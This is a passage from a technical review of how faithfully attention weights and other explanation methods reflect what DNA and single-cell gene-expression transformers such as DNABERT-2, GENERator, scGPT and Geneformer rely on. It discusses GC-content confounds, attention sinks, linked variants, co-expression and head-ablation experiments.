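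Comparing the models base by base also required converting token scores into scores for single bases. If a six-base token has a relevance of 0.6, each base can receive either the full 0.6 or an equal share of 0.1. Giving each base the full score brought the DNABERT-2 explanations closer to those of the convolutional networks. However, it multiplies each token's total relevance by its number of bases, so long tokens gain the most.

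The two models' explanations mostly agreed to some extent on promoters but much less on enhancers, possibly because the models used different evidence.

Kurth and colleagues tested faithfulness by altering up to half of each sequence, starting with the most relevant parts. Replacing these with unknown or complementary bases generally changed DNABERT-2's output more than the convolutional network's, but this may only mean that DNABERT-2 is more sensitive to damaged input. Comparisons within each model are more informative. In these, altering up to 20 per cent of the sequence, starting with the least relevant parts, had little effect. The relevance ranking therefore carries information about what DNABERT-2's output depends on. They tried no other explanation method on DNABERT-2, so the study can't show whether attention weights would have done worse.

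Every pattern that Kurth and colleagues extracted from the DNABERT-2 explanations matched a known motif. For promoters, the matches were GC-boxes, which are rich in G and C. But G and C made up 62 per cent of the bases in promoters and 48 per cent in the other sequences, so a model could do well by counting G and C, and its explanation would still highlight something that resembles a GC-box. They acknowledge that the model may be using GC-rich regions and that matches can be spurious.

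### Attention to the first position in GENERator

Attention in DNA models can also concentrate on positions with no regulatory meaning. Tzanakakis, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares (2026), in *Structure is not mechanism*, studied GENERator, which generates DNA from left to right. The first position received 37.9 per cent of mean incoming attention, 33 times its share under uniform attention. It received more attention than any other position in 78.8 per cent of observations of individual heads and layers. This is an attention sink like those in language models, so such sinks don't depend on training with human language.

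Tzanakakis and colleagues also disabled one component of a feed-forward network's output that was unusually large at the first position. The model's prediction loss changed as follows:

| Where they disabled the component | Prediction loss |
|---|---|
| Nowhere | 6.385 |
| Everywhere | 8.754 |
| First position only | 8.722 |
| Everywhere except the first position | 6.386 |

The model thus relies heavily on this component at the first position, although that position marks the start of the sequence and holds no regulatory site. The experiment did not alter the attention weights themselves, so it doesn't show that the component causes the sink or that the large weights are necessary.

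### When mutations and gradients miss repeated evidence

Gradients and simulated mutation, like leave-one-out importance, can miss duplicated evidence. If a model needs only one intact copy of a motif and a sequence contains two, no single-base mutation in either copy changes the output. Mutating two bases at once can reveal the copies, but a 200-base sequence has 179,100 possible double mutations, compared with 600 single ones.

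Using mutations to judge other methods has the same weakness. In *Utilizing Mutations to Evaluate Interpretability of Neural Networks on Genomic Data*, Ozbulak, Kang and colleagues (2022) used single-base mutations to compare seven methods on sites where cells begin to make a protein, and preferred relevance propagation. Such a test would penalise a method that correctly highlighted both copies of a motif.

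The same problem occurs with components inside a model. Tzanakakis and colleagues disabled two components of a feed-forward network's output in DNABERT-2. Disabling them separately raised the loss by only 0.022 and 0.006, but disabling them together raised it by 2.04.

Zhou, Huang and Li (2026), in *Position*, tested how far explanation methods agree. They applied simulated mutation, three gradient or deletion methods and the categorical Jacobian, but not attention weights, to three DNA models that predicted where five proteins bind. The average rank correlation between any two methods was below 0.4. For the 20 most important positions, the best agreement was a Jaccard similarity (the number of shared positions divided by the number that appear in either list) of 0.494. They describe this as agreement on fewer than half of the positions, but it means that the two lists shared about 13 of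 their 20 positions.

They also measured how well the most important region in each sequence overlapped the experimentally located motif. They show detailed results for one model, a hybrid called NTv3. In that model, overlap was fairly good for CTCF, a protein that binds a long and distinctive motif. It was close to zero in most sequences for SP1, which binds DNA rich in G and C, and for TBP, which binds DNA rich in A and T.

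These failures may not mean that the explanations are unfaithful. Zhou, Huang and Li matched sequences with and without binding sites by chromosome and length, but they don't mention matching the proportions of the letters. The model may therefore have learned to tell the sequences apart by those proportions, in which case an explanation that misses the motif could be faithful. Masking the positions ranked most important also had little effect on predictions for these two proteins. The methods may have chosen the wrong positions, as Zhou, Huang and Li suggest, or the evidence may be spread so widely that no small set of positions matters much.

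Models trained to predict DNA letters can also rate repeated sequences highly because their letters are easy to predict. *The Dark Regulome* (2026) ranked stretches of the genome by their importance to two such models and to Enformer. The two letter-predicting models shared 76 of their top 100 stretches, but neither shared any with Enformer. They ranked transposable elements (sequences that have copied themselves throughout the genome) highest, while Enformer ranked promoters and enhancers highest. Models can therefore agree on which stretches are important because they were trained on the same task, rather than because those stretches regulate genes.

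### Linked variants

Geneticists usually look for variants that affect a disease by testing each one separately. If variant A affects the disease and a linked variant B doesn't, B still appears associated with the disease. With the correlation of 0.8 from the earlier example, B's correlation with the disease is about 80 per cent of A's. A model that receives both variants can separate their effects only by using chromosomes that carry one without the other. These make up 10 per cent of chromosomes in the example, 1 per cent at a correlation of 0.98 and none at 1.

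This problem applies to SNVformer, a transformer that predicts gout from about 66,000 variants per person, along with age, sex and body-mass index. It reached an AUROC of 0.83 on about 4,700 people. Its developers have suggested using attention to identify the variants that contribute but, as Farooq and colleagues point out, did not evaluate the effect of linkage disequilibrium. The model also uses Linformer, a form of attention that needs less computation because it combines the keys and values of many positions before computing the weights. Each weight therefore applies to a mixture of variants, and the weights don't directly give a heat map of single variants.

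Correlation between variants is useful for other tasks, such as imputation, where a model infers variants that a laboratory did not measure from nearby linked ones. The imputation model STICI was most accurate in regions with tightly linked variants. If a head in such a model gives a linked neighbour a large weight, this may correctly describe how the model infers the missing variant, but it is not evidence that either variant affects a disease.

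None of these studies varied linkage disequilibrium under controlled conditions and measured the effect on attention. Researchers could do this with simulated genomes in which one variant affects the disease and a linked one doesn't. They could raise the correlation between the two in steps, train several models at each step, and compare the attention on each variant with how much changing it alters the model's prediction. Farooq and colleagues recommend a related check, evaluating models separately for different patterns of linkage disequilibrium and ancestries instead of on a single pooled test set.

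Zhou, Huang and Li advise researchers to use at least three explanation methods of different types and to compare the results with random scores and shuffled sequences. In their survey of 3,575 papers, 86 per cent used only one method. Using several would help detect unreliable explanations, but it wouldn't reveal which of two linked variants affects the disease. If a model relies on the wrong one, every faithful method should identify that variant as important.

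## Gene-expression models: co-expression versus regulation

Genes that are active in the same cells raise much the same problem as linked variants. If the activity of genes A and B rises and falls together, a model can predict B from A even if A has no influence on B. Researchers nevertheless use attention maps from models of gene activity to infer gene regulatory networks, which show which genes control others. Biologists can check these networks against experiments that silenced thousands of genes one at a time and measured how the other genes in the cell responded.

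### From a cell to a network

Cells make RNA copies of their active genes, and single-cell sequencing measures the expression of thousands of genes in each cell by counting those copies. scGPT and Geneformer, two transformers trained on millions of cells, treat a cell as a text and each gene as a token. In scGPT, a token combines the gene's identity with its expression, and the model learns to predict hidden expression values. Geneformer lists a cell's genes from most to least expressed, so a gene's expression appears only as its place in the list. It learns to predict hidden genes.

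To turn attention into a network, researchers run the model on many cells and record the attention weight from each gene's token to every other. Kendiukhov (2026), in *Systematic evaluation of single-cell foundation model interpretability*, averaged Geneformer's weights over all heads in a layer and then over all cells to get one score for each ordered pair of genes. If one of the two genes codes for a transcription factor, a protein that switches other genes on or off, researchers often take a high score as a sign that this protein regulates the other gene. The score can't show whether the protein raises or lowers that gene's activity, because attention weights are never negative.

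### Why genes rise and fall together

Two genes can be correlated because one regulates the other or because a third gene regulates both, much like the indirect correlations between positions in a protein. Differences between cell types can also produce correlations. Suppose two genes each have an average expression of 10 in liver cells and 0 in neurons, with independent variation of variance 1 within each type. In an equal mixture of the two types, their correlation is 25/26, or 0.96, but among liver cells alone it is 0. Sequencing can add further correlation because it captures more RNA from some cells than from others, which raises the counts of many genes at once.

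Models trained to predict hidden genes or expression values benefit from co-expression whatever its cause, so a large attention weight between two genes is not in itself evidence that one regulates the other.

### Predicting which genes respond

Kendiukhov's main test used experiments on K562 cells, a leukaemia cell line, in which biologists had silenced 2,024 genes with CRISPR interference. For each silenced gene, the task was to rank the other genes so that those whose expression changed came first. For Geneformer's attention, the test covered 280 silenced genes and used a layer chosen in advance from its results on brain tissue. Kendiukhov later repeated the comparison in RPE1 cells, a retinal cell line. The table gives AUROCs.

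| Score used to rank the genes | K562 | RPE1 |
|---|---|---|
| Attention between the silenced gene and the other gene | 0.704 | 0.747 |
| Correlation between the two | 0.703 | 0.658 |
| Share of cells in which the other gene goes undetected | 0.81 | 0.80 |
| Average expression of the other gene | 0.84 | 0.85 |
| Variance of the other gene | 0.88 | 0.87 |
| The last three combined | 0.895 | 0.942 |
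| Change from adding attention to these three | −0.0004 | +0.0001 |

In K562 cells, attention did no better than a plain correlation from a single dataset. Both did worse than the three single-gene measures, which require no model. A gene's variance is the same whichever other gene is silenced, so ranking by variance gives nearly the same list for every experiment. The variance ranking's AUROC of 0.88 means mostly the same genes are detected as changed each time, mainly because changes are easier to detect in genes with high expression or high variance.

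Adding attention to the single-gene measures also did not improve predictions across 559,720 gene pairs. This held for decision trees, which can combine inputs nonlinearly, and for tests on genes that the predictor had not seen in training.

Kendiukhov then compared each gene that changed with up to five unchanged genes of similar average expression, variance and detection rate. Attention's AUROC fell to 0.609 in K562 cells and 0.568 in RPE1 cells, and attention still added nothing to the single-gene measures. The K562 results are hard to reconcile, because if matching had removed the differences in single-gene measures, a score that reaches 0.609 by itself should have improved a predictor that has only those measures. Attention scores may be informative for ranking genes within one experiment but not comparable between experiments.

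To check that the method could detect real links, Kendiukhov simulated cells with a known network of 300 genes. Adding the pairwise scores raised the AUROC by 0.45 to 0.52. But the simulation gave every gene the same variance, so variance could not predict anything. The test shows that the method detects links when single-gene measures are uninformative, which is easier than improving on single-gene measures that already reach an AUROC of 0.895.

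### Controlling for expression

A second set of tests compared attention with TRRUST, a database of known links between transcription factors and their targets. In K562 cells, attention reached an AUROC of 0.66. After Kendiukhov removed the part of the scores that expression measures could predict, this fell to 0.54, a loss of about 76 per cent of the signal above chance. The AUROC for correlation fell only from 0.63 to 0.62. In RPE1 cells, the same adjustment lowered the AUROC for attention from 0.722 to 0.527 and raised that for correlation from 0.656 to 0.692.

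Kendiukhov also adjusted for the correlation between the two genes in each pair, and attention kept 97 per cent of its association with TRRUST. This is compatible with the earlier result because this control removes co-expression, while the earlier one removes what the expression of the individual genes can explain. Attention therefore seems to match TRRUST largely because it is higher for genes with certain expression levels, and only slightly because it reflects the correlations between genes.

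The title of the study's preprint, *Systematic Evaluation of Single-Cell Foundation Model Interpretability Reveals Attention Captures Co-Expression* (2026), fits poorly with its supplement, which identifies single-gene features, not co-expression, as the main confounder. The published title makes only the narrower claim that attention adds nothing to such features when predicting which genes respond.

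### Disabling the "regulatory" heads

Kendiukhov ranked Geneformer's 324 heads by how well their weights matched TRRUST, disabled the best-matching heads and repeated the K562 test. For comparison, Kendiukhov also ran the test with the same number of randomly chosen heads disabled.

| Heads disabled | Best match to TRRUST | Random |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.704 | 0.704 |
| 10 | 0.704 | 0.701 |
| 20 | 0.703 | 0.697 |
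| 50 | 0.701 | 0.704 |

Disabling 20 random heads caused a statistically significant decline, but none of the declines in the middle column is significant. Kendiukhov concludes that the heads that look regulatory matter less than random ones, and that the useful information is spread redundantly over the network. However, disabling 50 random heads had no significant effect, so the result for 20 may depend on which heads were drawn.

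The test may also have been unable to detect some of the changes. The starting AUROC of 0.704 comes from the attention weights in layer 13. If every condition was scored on that layer's weights, disabling anything computed after them could not affect the result. That would explain why the AUROC stayed at exactly 0.704 when all the heads in layer 14 or the feed-forward networks in layers 13 to 15 were disabled, but fell by 0.005 when the feed-forward network in layer 8 was disabled. It could also explain the difference between the two columns, because attention matches TRRUST best in late layers, while the random heads come from all layers.

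More fundamentally, the AUROC measures how well the remaining attention weights predict a laboratory result, and doesn't measure Geneformer's own predictions. In a separate check of the model's output, replacing the weights of the heads that matched TRRUST with equal weights changed the output 23 times as much as doing this to the same number of random heads. Late heads have a shorter path to the output, which may account for part of this difference.

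The published version adds a similar experiment on scGPT, which has 96 heads. In this experiment, the score is how well the attention weights agree with TRRUST.

| Tissue | AUROC before | Fall: 20 best heads | Fall: 20 random heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immune | 0.799 | 0.039 | 0.063 ± 0.041 |
| Kidney | 0.795 | 0.046 | 0.077 ± 0.054 |
| Brain | 0.781 | 0.101 | 0.067 ± 0.045 |

In scGPT, disabling the 20 best heads lowered the score less than disabling 20 random heads in two tissues and more in the third, but all three differences are within the variation between random draws. Unlike in Geneformer, the score clearly fell in both cases. These results therefore support the claim that no small group of heads holds the information, but not the claim that the heads are dispensable.

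### Results in attention's favour

Attention contains biological information that differs between layers. Kendiukhov compared Geneformer's attention weights in K562 cells with TRRUST and with STRING, a database of protein interactions. Geneformer's 18 layers are numbered from 0.

| Layer | Protein interactions (STRING) | Regulation (TRRUST) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.640 | 0.558 |
| 1 | 0.517 | 0.691 |
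| 8 | 0.530 | 0.631 |
| 13 | 0.574 | 0.708 |
| 15 | 0.525 | 0.750 |
| 17 | 0.485 | 0.664 |
| Correlation, for comparison | 0.562 | 0.649 |

Kendiukhov describes this as protein interactions in early layers and regulation in late ones. The overall trends are statistically significant, but the division is less clear-cut. The signal for protein interactions is strong only in the first layer, and the second layer already matches TRRUST better than correlation does. The TRRUST figures are based on only 175 known links, and the published version labels the comparison of layers exploratory.

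Attention also did better than chance in a test of individual transcription factors. For nine factors with at least four known targets among the genes tested, attention in layer 13 ranked the targets above other genes with an average AUROC of 0.654, and all nine factors scored above 0.5. In RPE1 cells, the average over 54 factors was only 0.559, with a standard deviation of 0.250.

The other favourable result comes from RPE1 cells, where attention clearly beat correlation at predicting which genes respond. But when biologists activated genes in K562 cells instead of silencing them, attention scored 0.55 and correlation 0.65. Attention's advantage also depended on which genes the test included. In one check on RPE1 cells, attention trailed correlation by 0.024 with 3,309 genes and led by 0.168 with the 2,000 most variable.

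Adding attention to the single-gene measures again made no difference, so Kendiukhov interprets the RPE1 result as a sign that attention is better than correlation at tracking how easily a gene changes. Attention can match known links without improving predictions because these are different tasks. A transcription factor may control a gene whose activity barely changes when the factor disappears, because other regulators compensate. Conversely, silencing a gene can affect many others through intermediates. On this view, attention can suggest links for laboratories to test but does not help predict an experiment's outcome.

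### Splitting the cells by state

Averaging attention weights over all cells can hide a link that exists in only some of them. Suppose a pair of genes has an attention weight of 0.30 in a cell type that makes up 10 per cent of the sample, and 0.02 in the rest. Its average is 0.048, so it ranks below a pair with a weight of 0.06 in every cell.

Kendiukhov's remedy, Cell-State Stratified Interpretability, groups cells that the model represents similarly, scores every pair of genes within each group, and usually keeps each pair's highest score. The first pair then scores 0.30 and the second 0.06. Five to seven groups worked best, and randomly assigned groups gave no improvement.

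The motivation was that scGPT's top-scoring links matched TRRUST less well with 1,000 kidney cells than with 200 in all nine comparisons. But TRRUST contained only 51 links among about 3.7 million possible pairs, so the F1 scores were all close to zero. The AUROC, which uses the whole ranking, rose from 0.86 with 200 cells to 0.93 with 3,000.

The published paper reports that stratification improved the recovery of known links in brain data by a factor of up to 1.85. In the preprint's supplement, the same figure appears in a table of simulated data, where the method received the correct cell groups and the F1 score rose from 0.486 to 0.900. The supplement reports much smaller gains for real attention weights from 497 brain cells. The largest gain in AUROC was 0.060, in layer 8, and layer 13, the best layer without stratification, did not improve. For each layer, Kendiukhov also reports the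 result from the best of several ways of combining the groups, which tends to exaggerate the gains.

According to its published description, the method scores gene pairs within each group by the correlation of their expression, not by attention. Stratification is a sensible way to reduce co-expression caused by differences between cell types, but the evidence that it makes attention maps more accurate is weak.

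### A blood test for ADHD

In *Rigorous validation of graph-based network analysis reappraises biologically coherent ADHD-associated transcriptomic modules* (Ali, 2026), attention conflicted with other measures of importance. The study used blood samples from 39 people with ADHD and 37 without, including 16 pairs of identical twins in which only one twin had the diagnosis. Its model was a graph attention network, in which a gene can attend only to its neighbours in a fixed graph. Ali linked two genes if their expression had a positive or negative correlation of at least 0.6 in magnitude, or if their proteins are known to interact, so co-expression partly determined which genes could attend to each other.

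Ali compared each gene's average attention with its SHAP value and its permutation importance, which is the fall in AUROC after shuffling that gene's values between people. The table gives the rank correlations.

| Comparison | All 475 genes | Top 100 genes |
|---|---|---|
| Attention and permutation importance | −0.35 | −0.57 |
| Attention and SHAP | −0.22 | −0.41 |

Genes with more attention thus tended to matter less by the other two measures, which were weakly correlated with each other (0.27). None of the 20 genes with the most attention ranked in the top 20 by either of those measures.

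The model may have learned nothing about ADHD. Its AUROC was 0.644 with the real diagnoses and averaged 0.613 with shuffled ones, a difference that chance could easily produce (p = 0.327), and each test group had only about 15 people. If so, its importance scores largely describe how it fits noise.

The negative relationship may also come partly from the graph. A gene's attention weights over its neighbours sum to 1, so they average 0.5 if it has two neighbours and 0.02 if it has 50. Average attention therefore tends to be high for poorly connected genes, while shuffling a well-connected gene disturbs many others. Ali mentions connectivity and the total amount of RNA in each sample as possible causes, but tested neither. The model also differs from scGPT and Geneformer in design, size and training, so the result doesn't show that their attention weights are inversely related to importance.

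### Unfaithful attention or a model that never learned regulation

An attention map can fail to show regulation because the weights misrepresent what the model uses, or because the model uses something other than regulation. Suppose gene X controls both A and B. If a model predicts B from A and the attention map highlights A, the map is faithful, but it would be a mistake to conclude that A regulates B. If the model instead predicts B from X and the map highlights A, the map is unfaithful, even though the model uses the regulator.

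| Comparison | What a mismatch indicates |
|---|---|
| Attention, and the effect of changing a gene in the model's input | The attention weights are unfaithful |
| The effect of changing a gene in the input, and of silencing it in cells | The model has not learned regulation |
| Attention, and the effect of silencing a gene in cells | Either, or both |

Most of Kendiukhov's tests use the third comparison, so they can't distinguish between the two failures. Ali's study uses the first comparison, but there may have been nothing in its model for the attention weights to reflect faithfully.

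Researchers could make all three comparisons with scGPT by lowering the expression of one transcription factor in the input, recording how the model's predictions for the other genes change, and comparing those changes with the attention weights and the CRISPR results. Because co-expressed genes can replace each other as inputs, the predictions may hardly change while the factor's co-expressed partners stay at their normal levels, so researchers would need to lower those as well.
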